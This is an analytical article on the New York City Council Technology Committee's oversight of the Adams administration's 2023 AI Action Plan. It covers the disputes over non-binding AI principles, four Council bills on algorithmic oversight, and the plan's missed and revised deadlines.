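# The New York City Council Technology Committee's oversight of the Adams administration's AI Action Plan

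## The 2023 plan and the committee that oversaw it

Between 2023 and 2025 the New York City Council's Committee on Technology and the administration of Mayor Eric Adams disagreed about how the city should govern its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). The administration worked from its AI Action Plan, a list of 37 actions published on 16 October 2023, and relied mostly on voluntary guidance for agencies. Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the committee, welcomed the plan but wanted its commitments written into law, with an office to oversee them.

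Most of the software at issue is older and more routine than ChatGPT. City agencies had for years used AI to choose which properties to inspect first or to predict public health threats. Such software is usually called an automated decision system when it makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. The city began trying to govern these systems six years before the plan.

### A task force, an officer and a new agency

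The Council made the first attempt at oversight with a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of their automated decision systems, according to *Automated Decision System Task Force* (Greyerbiehl, 2019), written for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group. Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration objected that publication would conflict with its vendors' contracts. The Council replaced the requirement with a task force and passed the bill in December 2017. It became Local Law 49 of 2018 without de Blasio's signature.

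Local Law 49 gave the task force six questions, including how a person could get an explanation of a decision that a system had helped to make, and how the city could find out whether a system disproportionately affected people of a particular race, age or other protected group. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) gathered more than 400 recommendations and reported in November 2019. Its central proposal was a permanent body inside city government to write citywide policy and help agencies apply it. The report is vague on much else because, as its members acknowledged, they worked by consensus and sometimes chose the more general of two recommendations. They also struggled with the law's definition, which covered any computerized algorithm that makes or assists decisions, including those in purely clerical tools. The law did not require the city to follow their recommendations.

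Outsiders were unimpressed by the task force. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reported that the group had found no quick answers, even on what "automated decision system" meant. The AI Now Institute, a research group, published a rival account of the process, *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019). Two task force members testified before the Committee on Technology in April 2019, well before Gutiérrez chaired it (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*).

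De Blasio acted on the central proposal at once. The New York City Mayor's Office's *Executive Order No. 50* (2019) created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer to write principles for agencies, design a way to assess their tools, and collect reports on the tools they used. The officer also had to set up a procedure for investigating complaints from people who believed a city algorithm had harmed them. A seven-member advisory committee would meet at least twice a year, and the Speaker of the City Council would appoint three of its members.

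The post lasted a little over two years. On 19 January 2022, less than three weeks into his term, Adams revoked de Blasio's order with *Executive Order 3* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2022). He renamed the city's technology department the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) and placed the cybersecurity, data analytics and privacy offices inside it. OTI took over the officer's general duties of guiding agencies in the responsible use of algorithms and educating the public. But Adams's order has no equivalent of the complaints procedure or the Speaker's three seats.

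Adams gave OTI authority that the officer had lacked. His order put it in charge of all citywide information technology, security and privacy matters, and directed every agency to cooperate as it issued policies and guidance. The order does not mention AI by name, so how far that authority covers AI is arguable, but OTI cites the order as the legal basis for its AI documents. When OTI later encouraged agencies where it might have instructed them, it did so at least partly by choice.

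De Blasio's administration began reporting on agencies' algorithms under an order he had issued. The City of New York's *2021 Algorithmic Tools Reporting* covered systems that used complex data analysis, supported agency decisions and had a material effect on the public. The Council made a yearly report compulsory through Local Law 35 of 2022. The law, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *New York City Council No. 1806-A*, defines an "algorithmic tool" as technology derived from AI, predictive analytics or similar methods that helps make decisions materially affecting the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests. It excludes spreadsheets, spellcheckers and tools for purely internal management.

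By 31 December each year, every agency must list the algorithmic tools it used in the prior calendar year. For each tool it gives:

- the name and a short description
- the purpose
- the type and source of the data
- how the agency uses the output
- any vendor's involvement
- the month and year when use began, if known

The mayor's office sends the compiled list to the mayor and the Speaker by 31 March. Agencies may not disclose anything that would break other laws, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation. The law does not require them to report whether a tool is accurate or has been checked for bias, and they need no approval before they start using one. So the city had an inventory but few rules, and in February 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, concluded that it lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller*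 (2023).

### Thirty-seven actions and two kinds of deadline

Eight months later, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) published *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2023). OTI defined AI broadly, as "an umbrella term without precise boundaries" for techniques that use data to make predictions, rankings, recommendations or other decisions. The definition covers statistical regression, cashless tolling and chatbots. OTI noted that "AI" and "algorithmic tool" are not synonyms, because some tools reportable under Local Law 35 involve no AI and the law does not cover all AI.

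The scope was much narrower than the definition because OTI dealt only with city government's own use of AI. It left private companies and the job market to other agencies, such as the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which already enforced a separate law on bias audits of automated hiring tools.

To prepare the plan, OTI interviewed more than fifty staff members from eighteen agencies and offices, including the police, the schools and the Department of Social Services. It also consulted experts from ten outside organizations, such as the research institute Data & Society, New York University's Center for Responsible AI and the industry group Tech:NYC. The City Council does not appear on the list of agencies and offices or the list of outside organizations.

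OTI sorted the actions into seven initiatives:

| Initiative | Actions | Examples, with deadlines from October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance framework | 8 | Set up a steering committee (complete within 3 months); develop a risk assessment and project review process (initiate within 12 months) |
| 2. External relationships | 5 | Set up an advisory network (initiate within 3 months) |
| 3. Public engagement | 5 | Hold introductory listening sessions (complete within 6 months) |
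| 4. Knowledge and skills | 7 | Survey agency executives on the skills they need (complete within 12 months) |
| 5. Support for AI projects | 5 | Identify tools that the city could build itself (complete within 9 months) |
| 6. Buying AI | 5 | Publish a directory of AI tools already bought for agencies to share (complete within 12 months); write procurement standards (complete within 24 months) |
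| 7. Updates and reporting | 2 | Publish an annual progress report (initiate within 12 months) |

OTI gave seventeen of the plan's 37 actions the deadline "Complete within 12 months", meaning that a finished product should exist after a year. It marked another seventeen "Initiate within 12 months, then ongoing", which meant only that work should have begun by then, and the last three simply "ongoing". The risk assessment process, arguably the most important action for anyone worried about a harmful tool, was in the second group, and OTI set no date by which agencies would have to put their projects through it.

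The plan set deadlines for starting some actions and for completing others, and the difference caused confusion from the day of the launch. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer and the head of OTI, told reporters that day that 27 of the actions "will be completed within the next year" (New York City Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). OTI had scheduled 29 actions for the first year, but had committed to completing only 16 of them and to starting the other 13. Wray (2023), in *New York sets out an action plan on artificial intelligence*, correctly reported that 29 actions would be "started or completed". Government Technology's *NYC Reveals Progress, Guidance on Generative AI* later repeated the figure of 27 completions. OTI's annual reports then combined actions "initiated or completed" in a single total, and OTI changed the deadlines for two procurement actions from completing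 them to starting them. The totals are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which actions OTI had committed to completing and which it had committed only to starting.

### The committees and the guidance

OTI set up the two advisory bodies in the first year. According to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024), leaders from 16 agencies sat on the AI Steering Committee and met every quarter to review OTI's progress, compare experiences and discuss risks. The AI Advisory Network consisted of outside experts from industry, academia and civic groups, who commented on draft policies and on methods for testing AI models. By the second year, OTI was consulting the network on an ad hoc basis, according to its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). Under the plan, the steering committee was supposed to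 provide "oversight" as well as input, but OTI's account of the meetings does not suggest that the committee could approve or refuse an agency's tool. OTI chose the members of the advisory network itself, whereas de Blasio's order had reserved seats for the Speaker's appointees.

The main policy document followed in March 2024. In the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), subtitled *Principles & Definitions*, OTI set out five principles:

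- **Validity and reliability.** The city should check that a tool suits its task and keep monitoring its performance as conditions change.
- **Social responsibility.** Agencies should seek fair outcomes. They should consider looking for bias in training data, assessing risks before deployment and keeping a person involved in decisions. They should also consider the environmental cost.
- **Information privacy.** Agencies must keep to the city's existing law on identifying information.
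- **Cybersecurity.** The city should build AI systems with security in mind from the start.
- **Trust and transparency.** Agencies should consider whether to consult the public, disclose or explain their use of AI, or offer a human alternative.

OTI "encourages agencies to consider these principles", so an agency that considered a bias test and decided against it would have done everything OTI asked. The privacy principle is firmer because it rests on a law that already bound the agencies. Alex Foard, who helped write the document, told the committee in October 2024 that the principles were a foundation for later policy, according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's explanation of the purpose and development of AI principles* (2024). The text supports that description, since OTI promised in it to build the principles into its later rules. The principles' effect therefore depended largely on whether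 OTI issued those rules.

At the same time, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) issued its *Preliminary Use Guidance* on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. OTI told agencies, among other things, to consult their privacy officers before using such tools.

Both documents got second versions on 30 December 2025, in the last days of the Adams administration. The revised principles are the same five, with more on workers' jobs and on energy and water use, and OTI still "encourages" agencies to consider them. In the definitions, OTI expanded the test of "materially impact" that it had written to help agencies comply with Local Law 35. The test now includes tools that produce or edit information for the public, which could bring more chatbots and translation software into the yearly reports.

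The *NYC Use Guidance*, the new generative AI guidance from the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), is far more practical than the old guidance. It gives questions to ask and sample cases for each principle. For example, it is "poor practice" to release a chatbot without involving its prospective users, or to publish AI-written answers that no employee has reviewed. A few cases have stronger labels. Making images for an unreleased city project through a personal account on a free generator is "prohibited", and reporting a summarization tool under Local Law 35 is "required". Those obligations come from the citywide cybersecurity policies and the Council's own statute, respectively. OTI used only "should" for fairness and reliability, where it had no such rule to rely on.

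### What the committee could do

The Committee on Technology oversees OTI but does not run it. It can question officials at public hearings, and the City Charter allows it to require testimony under oath. It examines OTI's budget before the full Council votes on the city's spending, and its members write and amend bills. It cannot stop an agency from using a tool, penalize one that ignores the principles or order OTI to turn guidance into rules. Hearings can produce evidence and embarrass officials, but the committee's complaint was that the guidance did not bind anyone, and the main remedy for that was legislation. A bill that the committee approves still needs a majority of the full Council, and a two-thirds vote to override the mayor if he vetoes it.

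On 20 September 2023, a month before the plan came out, Gutiérrez, a Brooklyn Democrat, and her committee joined the Education Committee in questioning the Department of Education about AI in schools. According to the New York City Council's (2023) summary of the session, software that the department buys through its central contracts must pass a security and data protection review led by OTI, but software that a single school adopts on its own, including free software, does not always go through that review. Department officials said they had tried to get more schools to take part, but the Council cautioned that unvetted products might still be in use. The officials also testified that parents and students could not opt out of data collection.

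OTI, which led the reviews, was not there. "I wished we would have had them present answering questions," Gutiérrez said in City & State's *Better understanding the risks of AI for New York City agencies*. She had heard from colleagues around the government that they were "messing around" with generative AI, but she did not have a good sense of how each agency was using it. The annual lists under Local Law 35 would not have helped her much, since an employee who tries a chatbot on internal paperwork is probably not using an algorithmic tool as the law defines it. Asked about progress on AI beyond the schools, she said she did not think the Council was working on it.

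When Adams launched the AI Action Plan, he presented it as a way to govern AI properly while other cities avoided it. He also unveiled a chatbot for business owners. Council member Julie Menin spoke in support at the event and said she was introducing AI bills. In a statement to amNewYork, Gutiérrez applauded the administration for "making progress" but said similar commitments had too often fallen short. "It remains to be seen whether these promises will translate into tangible results," she said, adding that she and her colleagues were working on several bills to write the guidelines into law.

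She introduced one of them that same week. As Wray reported, it would have created an Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity to evaluate AI systems before the city used them. The office could also have acted as an ombudsman for automated decisions, reviving something close to the complaints procedure that Adams had revoked in 2022. A later version of the bill became part of the GUARD Act, a package the Council passed in November 2025.

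## What the administration and its critics argued in October 2024

Gutiérrez introduced her bill, Intro 1223, on 19 October 2023, three days after OTI published the plan. It lapsed at the end of the Council's session that December, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1223* (2023). She proposed the same office again in Intro 199 on 28 February 2024, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). On 28 October 2024, the Committee on Technology considered Intro 199 and three other bills at a hearing on the plan.

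Alex Foard, OTI's executive director of research and collaboration, spoke for the administration. He answered questions for nearly an hour and a half, according to citymeetings.nyc's machine-generated transcript, *Committee on Technology* (2024). He said several times that OTI shared the committee's goals, but he objected to all four bills.

### The four bills

Gutiérrez did not write Intro 199 as a reply to the plan. The text in New York City Council's *Int. No. 199* still carries a drafting date of 28 September 2023, left over from the earlier version. Under the bill, the head of OTI would have set up an Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity in consultation with the commissioner of investigation, and the mayor would have appointed its director. The office's main duties were to:

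- analyze the tools that agencies gave it, to find out whether they led to biased or unlawfully discriminatory decisions
- assess tools before agencies deployed them
- take complaints from the public about discriminatory outcomes, and investigate them
- run a website where people could comment on a particular tool or ask about it
- compile the yearly reports under Local Law 35, which agencies would have had to extend to tools they planned to use in the next calendar year

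The office could have recommended changes, but the bill gave it no power to order them, to stop an agency from using a tool, or to penalize an agency that ignored its advice.

Julie Menin's Intro 926 most directly addressed the complaint that OTI's guidance was not binding. She explained in citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Julie Menin discusses AI governance and introduces Intro 926* that the city would write rules setting minimum practices for agencies using AI. These might include testing for bias and reducing risks to personal data. The city would review the practices every year and report on compliance every two years.

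Gutiérrez's other bill, Intro 1024, would have required the city to publish a list of approved AI tools. The list, updated every six months, would give each tool's name, who had approved it and when the city discontinued it, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1024* (2024). GovTech's *New York City May Soon Publicize Approved AI Tools* reported that she wanted the list to be public by 1 February.

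Council Member Keith Powers introduced Intro 1099 five days before the hearing. The bill would have required agencies to include in their Local Law 35 reports how many city jobs each tool had eliminated or displaced, how many salaries had changed because of it and how many employees had needed new training, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1099* (2024).

### OTI's case for waiting

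OTI did not claim that its principles were enough. Foard's best argument, in citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's response on the evolving nature of AI policy* (2024), was that the work should be done in stages. Few governments comparable to New York's, if any, had a complete, detailed AI framework that OTI could copy. OTI had therefore planned to spend the first year learning what agencies were doing and stating the city's values, and the second writing more concrete policy. Foard did not want to "rush into" new programs before OTI understood the gaps in the existing ones.

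He also thought AI was too varied for uniform requirements. Agencies have different missions and the technologies differ, he said in citymeetings.nyc's *OTI explains their approach to AI governance and existing efforts* (2024). A requirement that suits a tool for ranking building inspections may make little sense for translation software.

He made a similar point about enforcement, saying he did not see how one mechanism could cover all of the plan's actions, which included staff training, public engagement and a study of what agencies needed to buy, according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's explanation of the diverse nature of the AI Action Plan activities* (2024). Some actions would produce enforceable policies and others would produce resources. His point is reasonable for actions such as public engagement, but the committee was asking about the principles and the risk reviews, where enforcement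 makes sense.

Foard saw OTI's job as supporting agencies and helping them use technology well, according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's approach to supporting agencies in AI implementation* (2024). He cited Local Law 35 as an example of how OTI oversees compliance, since it manages the deadlines and makes sure agencies report, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 compliance and OTI's role in overseeing reporting* (2024). The example supports his critics' case at least as much as his own, because agencies file those reports under a law the Council passed.

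His objections to the individual bills varied in strength. In citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199*, he said Intro 199 might "unintentionally dismantle" OTI's work on a risk assessment process and its staffing arrangements for the Local Law 35 reports. He also said the new office would take over some duties of the city's Commission on Human Rights, which investigates discrimination. He was partly right, because the bill moved the reports to the new office and required the office to investigate complaints of discrimination. But the bill gave the office no enforcement powers, and since the head of OTI would have set up the office, OTI could presumably have moved its existing work there.

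Gutiérrez asked Foard which unintended effects he had in mind. She also asked how OTI's position fit with Mayor Adams's support, as she understood it, for a state bill for a similar office. Foard replied that OTI supported the "ultimate goal", and returned to the risk assessment process and the Commission on Human Rights. He did not address the state bill, at least in the exchange in citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of Intro 199*.

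Foard argued against Intro 926, saying that rules would soon be out of date and that the time OTI spent amending them would slow its guidance, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 926*. Menin found this "shocking". She told him that rules need not be rigid and could allow for changes in technology, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Julie Menin questions OTI on AI governance and responsible use* (2024). When he answered that OTI needed as much flexibility as possible, she called it "an abdication of the agency's duty". Foard's concern is reasonable for detailed technical rules, which do become outdated. It is much weaker for a rule requiring an agency to test a tool for bias before using it, and Menin's bill had a yearly review in any case.

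He came closest to agreement on Intro 1024. He supported the aim of transparency, and OTI was already preparing a directory of the AI tools that agencies had bought. But he objected that the bill assumed a "blanket approval process", in which the city would approve a tool regardless of what an agency wanted it for (citymeetings.nyc, *Feedback on Introduction 1024*, 2024). Gutiérrez said she had just reread the bill and could not see where it assumed that (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member criticizes OTI's opposition to proposed AI legislation*).

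But one of OTI's critics had noticed the same problem. In *Use of Automated Decision Systems & AI by NYC agencies*, her written testimony for Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defense office that wanted tougher bills, Gosdigian (2024) feared that an agency would treat a tool's place on the list as permission to use it for a completely different purpose. She proposed requiring the city to state in writing which purposes it had approved. That would have largely met Foard's objection, which was a reason to amend the bill rather than drop it.

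On Intro 1099, OTI argued that AI would augment the city's workforce rather than replace it. Foard agreed that the city should study the effects on workers, but thought a single tool was unlikely to have a one-to-one effect on staff numbers, duties or pay, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 1099* (2024). The effect of one tool can be hard to isolate. If an office adopts a chatbot in the same year that its budget falls, and then loses two positions, its managers may not know which change was responsible.

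### What would make an agency comply

Gutiérrez told Foard that she thought the principles were good, but she wanted to know what would make an agency follow them. *Non-mandatory nature of OTI's AI principles* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024) records that she asked him to confirm that they were not mandatory. Foard said that they clearly showed the city's position and, when she asked again, called them "pretty strict guidelines", without ever giving a plain yes or no.

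She then asked what happened to an agency that did not follow the AI principles. He named no consequence, replying that the principles were "not prescriptive processes" but guidelines for agencies to keep in mind, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Lack of enforcement mechanisms for AI principles* (2024).

His answer to a milder question, whether any agencies had begun to use the principles, supported Gutiérrez's case more. He said in citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of agency integration of AI principles* (2024) that OTI had "a lot of confidence" about privacy and cybersecurity because existing law and policy already supported those two. OTI still had to build the policies for risk assessment and validity. He was therefore surest of compliance where agencies already had binding obligations, which was close to what she had been arguing.

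At the hearing, Gutiérrez said that OTI was telling the Council it did not need the bills because the plan would cover the same ground, yet it was "not giving me any confidence" that anyone would enforce the plan (citymeetings.nyc, *Debate on the necessity of formal agreements with agencies for AI principles*, 2024). She asked whether OTI needed a formal written agreement with every agency, and whether it had spoken to the Mayor's Office of Operations. Foard said that OTI had written the principles down to give agencies a reference point. In her press release that day, Gutiérrez said that "Advisory networks and expertise without implementation are academic exercises" (New York City Council, *NYC COUNCIL TECHNOLOGY COMMITTEE HEARING REVEALS OTI’S RESISTANCE*, 2024).

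### Who checks a tool, and who can stop it

The principles call for "the city" to monitor AI tools from the first idea to deployment, and Gutiérrez tried to find out who in the city would do this. She suggested that Adams's Executive Order 3 had already given OTI the authority to assess whether a tool worked. According to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's authority and role in assessing AI solutions* (2024), Foard answered that OTI had formal processes for cybersecurity and privacy but mostly gave advice on AI, "to the extent that agencies have questions". OTI also tried to make sure that agencies' proposals were consistent with the principles.

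In citymeetings.nyc's *Responsibility for monitoring AI tools from ideation to deployment* (2024), he explained that agencies are responsible for their own technology. AI tools go through the same reviews as other software, and OTI would add a monitoring process for AI in the plan's second year.

Gutiérrez asked, "What is monitoring?" Foard admitted that OTI had to get more specific. He said the idea was to understand a tool's risks, take measures to reduce them and then check that the measures worked, according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's current and future role in monitoring AI tools used by agencies* (2024). OTI was building all of this "from scratch". Gutiérrez then asked whether OTI might recommend that an agency stop using a particular tool. Foard thought it was "too early" to know what the process would be, according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's capacity to recommend ceasing use of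 AI tools* (2024).

These answers are consistent with his argument about sequence, since OTI could hardly describe the powers of a process it had not designed. They also suggest that, a year into the plan, an agency could start using an AI tool without anyone outside the agency checking it for accuracy or bias.

### What the public would know

Council Member Robert Holden asked whether people had anywhere to complain about an agency's AI. Foard discussed OTI's approach to transparency and the need to consider existing processes, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Holden questions OTI on AI complaint mechanisms and public transparency* (2024). Near the end of the questioning, Gutiérrez asked how people would learn that a tool had helped make a decision about them.

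In citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion on mechanisms for informing the public about AI/ADS decisions* (2024), Foard said that the annual list under Local Law 35 shows which tools agencies use, and confirmed that the public has to wait until spring for it. He said that whether a particular person hears about a tool depends on the agency's own procedures, and that the city had no "unified portal". The list does not help that person much, because it describes tools rather than individual decisions.

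Gutiérrez asked whether the plan at least encouraged agencies to notify people. Foard said OTI had included notice in its principles and its generative AI guidance but would not recommend a "one size fits all" approach (citymeetings.nyc, *Transparency measures in the AI Action Plan and principles document*, 2024). He also said some technologies might not be able to support individual notices (citymeetings.nyc, *Balancing transparency with agency limitations in AI/ADS notifications*, 2024). That is a good reason for exceptions, but it does not explain why an agency that could easily add a line to a decision letter should be free not to.

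Council Member Vickie Paladino, a Queens Republican, worried more about privacy. In citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Paladino expresses concerns about AI, privacy, and public engagement* (2024), she pointed out that OTI's principles committed the city to extending its privacy protections to AI, but the city's privacy policies dated from February 2023 and did not address AI. She asked when that would change. Foard did not want to give her a wrong date and offered to ask the city's privacy office, according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI addresses concerns about privacy protection and public engagement in AI implementation* (2024). Paladino also asked where OTI had held its three public listening sessions that summer. All three had been online, but Foard said OTI hoped to hold others in person with community organizations.

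Paladino was thinking of her older constituents, who find AI frightening. In citymeetings.nyc's *Addressing AI challenges for older generations* (2024), she said the word "monitoring" made her think of "Big Brother" and asked to hear about the next session so she could bring people. Foard had meant the monitoring of software, not residents, but he agreed that OTI should adapt its message to different groups. Paladino also described people who call a utility about a bill, get a menu of buttons to press and never reach anyone who can answer an unusual question. In citymeetings.nyc's *Concerns about AI in automated customer service* (2024), Foard conceded that he had no simple answer but said OTI wanted to learn what residents needed.

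### The outside witnesses

Bryan Lozano, who directs Tech:NYC's foundation, testified for the technology industry and was more favorable to the bills than OTI had been. He supported Intro 1024 because residents should have some insight into when agencies use AI, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Bryan Lozano* (2024). He wanted the city to regulate AI by its level of risk instead of banning particular uses, and to keep simple software out of the definitions. He warned that companies might no longer want to work with the city if it regulated too heavily.

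According to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member emphasizes need for more information and enforcement*, Gutiérrez told Lozano that she could not assume every agency would read the plan and follow it voluntarily, so the city needed an enforcement mechanism. Lozano agreed and promised to find out what Tech:NYC's members thought.

Civil liberties groups all wanted stronger bills, but they disagreed about whether to support these ones. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project welcomed Intros 199, 926 and 1024 as a foundation and criticized each of them in citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Darío Maestro* (2024):

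- Intro 926 did not specify the standards that tools should meet or what an audit should test for.
- Intro 199 created an office that could only advise. He wanted it to be able to investigate agencies, penalize them and make them correct a harmful tool, and ideally to subpoena the code.
- Intro 1024 had no public approval process, so an administration could "rubber stamp" any tool onto the list.

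He thought the three bills would work together once those gaps were closed, with the rules setting standards, the list admitting only tools that met them, and the office enforcing both. He recommended a moratorium on AI in sensitive areas such as housing, employment, law enforcement and social services until the city had standards.

Gosdigian supported Intro 199 with reservations and asked that Intro 926 include consequences for agencies that broke the rules, such as losing permission to use the tool until they complied or giving the people they had harmed the right to sue. She also expected the police to rely heavily on an exception in Intro 199 for disclosures that would endanger public safety. That exception was already in Local Law 35, and the bill would have kept it.

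The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) opposed Intros 199, 926 and 1024 as written. Daniel Schwarz, its privacy and technology strategist, said that the bills lacked clear requirements, covered too little and risked entrenching ineffective regulation, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz* (2024). He wanted agencies to assess each tool's validity, its potential for discrimination and its accessibility to people with disabilities. He also wanted them to notify the people affected and let them contest the result. NYCLU's *Testimony Before the New York City Council Committee on Technology* recommends three models for the Council: two state bills (the Digital Fairness Act and the Bossware and Oppressive Technology Act) and a circular letter on AI from the state's Department of Financial Services.

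### Where the sides parted

OTI and the committee agreed on more than the tone of the hearing suggests. Nobody in these exchanges attacked the content of the principles. OTI had promised a process for assessing risks before deployment, which Intro 199 would have required. Gutiérrez wanted a public list of tools, and OTI was preparing a directory.

The administration and its critics disagreed mainly over whether the Council should legislate before OTI had finished its own designs. Foard's case for waiting depended on OTI producing its risk assessment and monitoring processes in the second year. But the plan gave no date for finishing the risk assessment process, and the committee had no way to impose one. A statute could have set a deadline, but the Council might have fixed some details too early and had to amend them.

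They also disagreed about enforcement, although Gutiérrez's questions suggested stronger enforcement than her bill would have provided. Foard wanted agencies to make their own decisions with OTI's advice. Intro 199 would have added a second adviser, required to publish its recommendations, but agencies could still have ignored both advisers.

Foard wanted each agency to work out its own approach to notifying the public, while Gutiérrez wanted people to understand when a tool had been used to make a decision they received. Intro 199 would have given people somewhere to complain and ask questions. It would not have required agencies to tell them when a tool had been used in their case, which was one of the protections Schwarz had asked for.

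## Whether the plan delivered without enforcement

By October 2025, the end of the plan's second year, OTI had drafted the risk assessment process that Foard had asked the committee to wait for. It had tried the process on several agency projects but had not finished it. OTI had completed most of the plan's other actions, though fewer than its published totals suggest.

### Counting the actions

The first annual progress report came out twelve days before the October 2024 hearing. In it, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation wrote that it had "initiated or completed" 30 of the 37 actions. Foard told the committee the number was 31, according to citymeetings.nyc. The table at the back of the report lists 24 actions as complete, eight as in progress and five as "to come", which puts the number initiated or completed at 32.

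Those differences are small compared with the gap between the actions OTI had begun and the 24 it had finished. Even the committee confused the two. In its press release on the hearing, the New York City Council said OTI had "completed" 31 actions.

A year later, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) reported that 35 actions were complete or in progress, up five, with two still to come. Of the 35, 27 were complete, only three more than the year before. For each of those three, OTI had promised only to "explore" something: partnerships with outside groups, a program to bring in AI talent for limited periods, and new shared contracts.

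The plan's original deadlines are a better test. OTI had promised to finish sixteen actions in the first year and had finished twelve of them by October 2024, some a few months late. For example, it held its first public listening sessions in the summer of 2024, although they were due by April. It finished a thirteenth action in the second year. It had also begun all seventeen actions it had promised only to begin by a certain date.

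Ten actions were unfinished after two years:

| Action | Original deadline | Status in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 Risk assessment and project review | Initiate within 12 months | In progress |
| 1.8 Monitoring of tools in operation | Initiate within 24 months | In progress |
| 3.4 Guidance for agencies on engaging the public | Complete within 12 months | In progress |
| 4.7 AI skills in job descriptions and titles | Initiate within 18 months | In progress |
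| 5.2 Example project lifecycles and bottlenecks | Initiate within 12 months | In progress |
| 5.3 Roles of OTI and agencies in AI projects | Complete within 12 months | In progress |
| 5.4 Scaling and reuse of in-house projects | Ongoing | To come |
| 5.5 Implementation support, tracking and risk analysis | Ongoing | To come |
| 6.2 Directory of AI tools already bought | Complete within 12 months | In progress |
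| 6.4 Procurement standards | Complete within 24 months | In progress |

OTI was on schedule with risk assessment and monitoring because it had promised only to start them. It had made progress on both since the hearing, and by October 2025 it had drafts of a risk taxonomy, an assessment policy, a review process and a monitoring process. It expected to publish its new policy documents "imminently".

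Most of what OTI had finished was work it could do by itself or by calling people together, such as setting up committees, surveying agencies and building a website. Much of what remained would affect how agencies choose, buy and run their software, which is where Gutiérrez had expected a voluntary plan to be weakest. That work is also harder, and a law might not have sped it up much. OTI warned in 2024 that agencies could face shrinking innovation budgets and a lack of staff expertise, and a statutory deadline would not have fixed either. But OTI changed two of the plan's deadlines for buying AI by itself, which it could not have done if they had been set by law.

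### Two deadlines that moved

When an agency buys an AI tool, it may learn little about how the tool works. In the city's 2025 list of algorithmic tools, the entries for the police department's facial recognition and gunshot detection software both describe the training data as "proprietary to the vendor". An agency has the most leverage to ask for more information before it signs the contract. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation recognized this in the 2023 plan, whose sixth initiative was meant partly to address transparency problems in outside vendors' tools.

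The initiative had five actions. OTI would first find out where agencies needed help with AI contracts (6.1), then share a directory of the tools the city had already bought, with guidance on their appropriate use (6.2). It would support trials of new tools (6.3). It would write contract standards, terms or guidance, which might cover performance, explainability, fairness, privacy and environmental impact (6.4). It would also explore shared or citywide contracts for tools in high demand (6.5).

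OTI marked the needs assessment and the support for trials complete in 2024. The directory was due on 16 October 2024, the day OTI published its first progress report. In that report, OTI changed the 12-month goal from completing the directory to starting it. It said the change reflected "an opportunity to critically analyze how agencies procure AI tools" and to learn from their shared experiences.

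The contract standards were due on 16 October 2025, and OTI changed that deadline in the same way that day. This time it said that the technology was constantly evolving and that it wanted its work to remain timely and useful. Work on the standards was already underway, and OTI promised to move it forward before the next annual report. It marked the fifth action, exploring shared contracts, complete before it had finished the standards that such contracts might include.

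OTI disclosed both changes, and the plan had allowed for revisions. Its reasons are also plausible, because contract terms written for the chatbots of 2023 might have suited later products badly. But OTI gave no new completion date with either explanation. Twelve days before the hearing where Foard raised objections to Gutiérrez's bill for a public list, OTI had dropped its deadline for finishing the directory. A year after that hearing, the directory was still in progress.

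### What agencies disclosed

Unlike the voluntary parts of the plan, Local Law 35 required agencies to file annual reports whether or not they agreed with OTI's principles. The law worked better in some respects, but the committee found that the required reports were not always complete.

At a hearing in March 2024, Gutiérrez told Fraser that the committee could not find the report for 2023, and he promised to find it, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Can the 2023 report on AI use across city government*. If she meant the report on tools used in 2023, it was not due until the end of March.

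In October she asked Foard about the contents. He said that agencies had achieved "100% compliance" in all four years of reporting, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024). That figure does not mean that the lists were complete, because each agency decides which of its tools to report and certifies that it has complied with the law, as Foard explained in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). OTI advises agencies and sometimes discusses their submissions with them, but Foard said "we accept that certification".

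Gutiérrez had reason to doubt some of the certifications. State auditors had found three AI tools at the Department of Education that were missing from the reports for both 2022 and 2023, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on discrepancies between state comptroller's audit and agency reports* (2024). They had also found that the Department of Buildings had a tool for spotting defects in building facades, though the department reported no tools for 2023.

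Foard could not explain these omissions, but he pointed out that agencies have to report only the tools that meet every part of the law's definition. OTI's guidance, for example, excludes a model that predicts which city vehicles will break down, because it has no material effect on the public. A tool that looks for dangerous facades seems more likely to qualify, but that would depend on how the department used it.

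Readers of the reports cannot check such judgments. Earlier reports gave both the number of tools that agencies identified and the number they reported, so readers could see any gap between the two. The city dropped the first number when it moved from de Blasio's order to Local Law 35. Foard agreed to look again at what OTI had on the Department of Buildings, but the department later reported zero tools for both 2024 and 2025.

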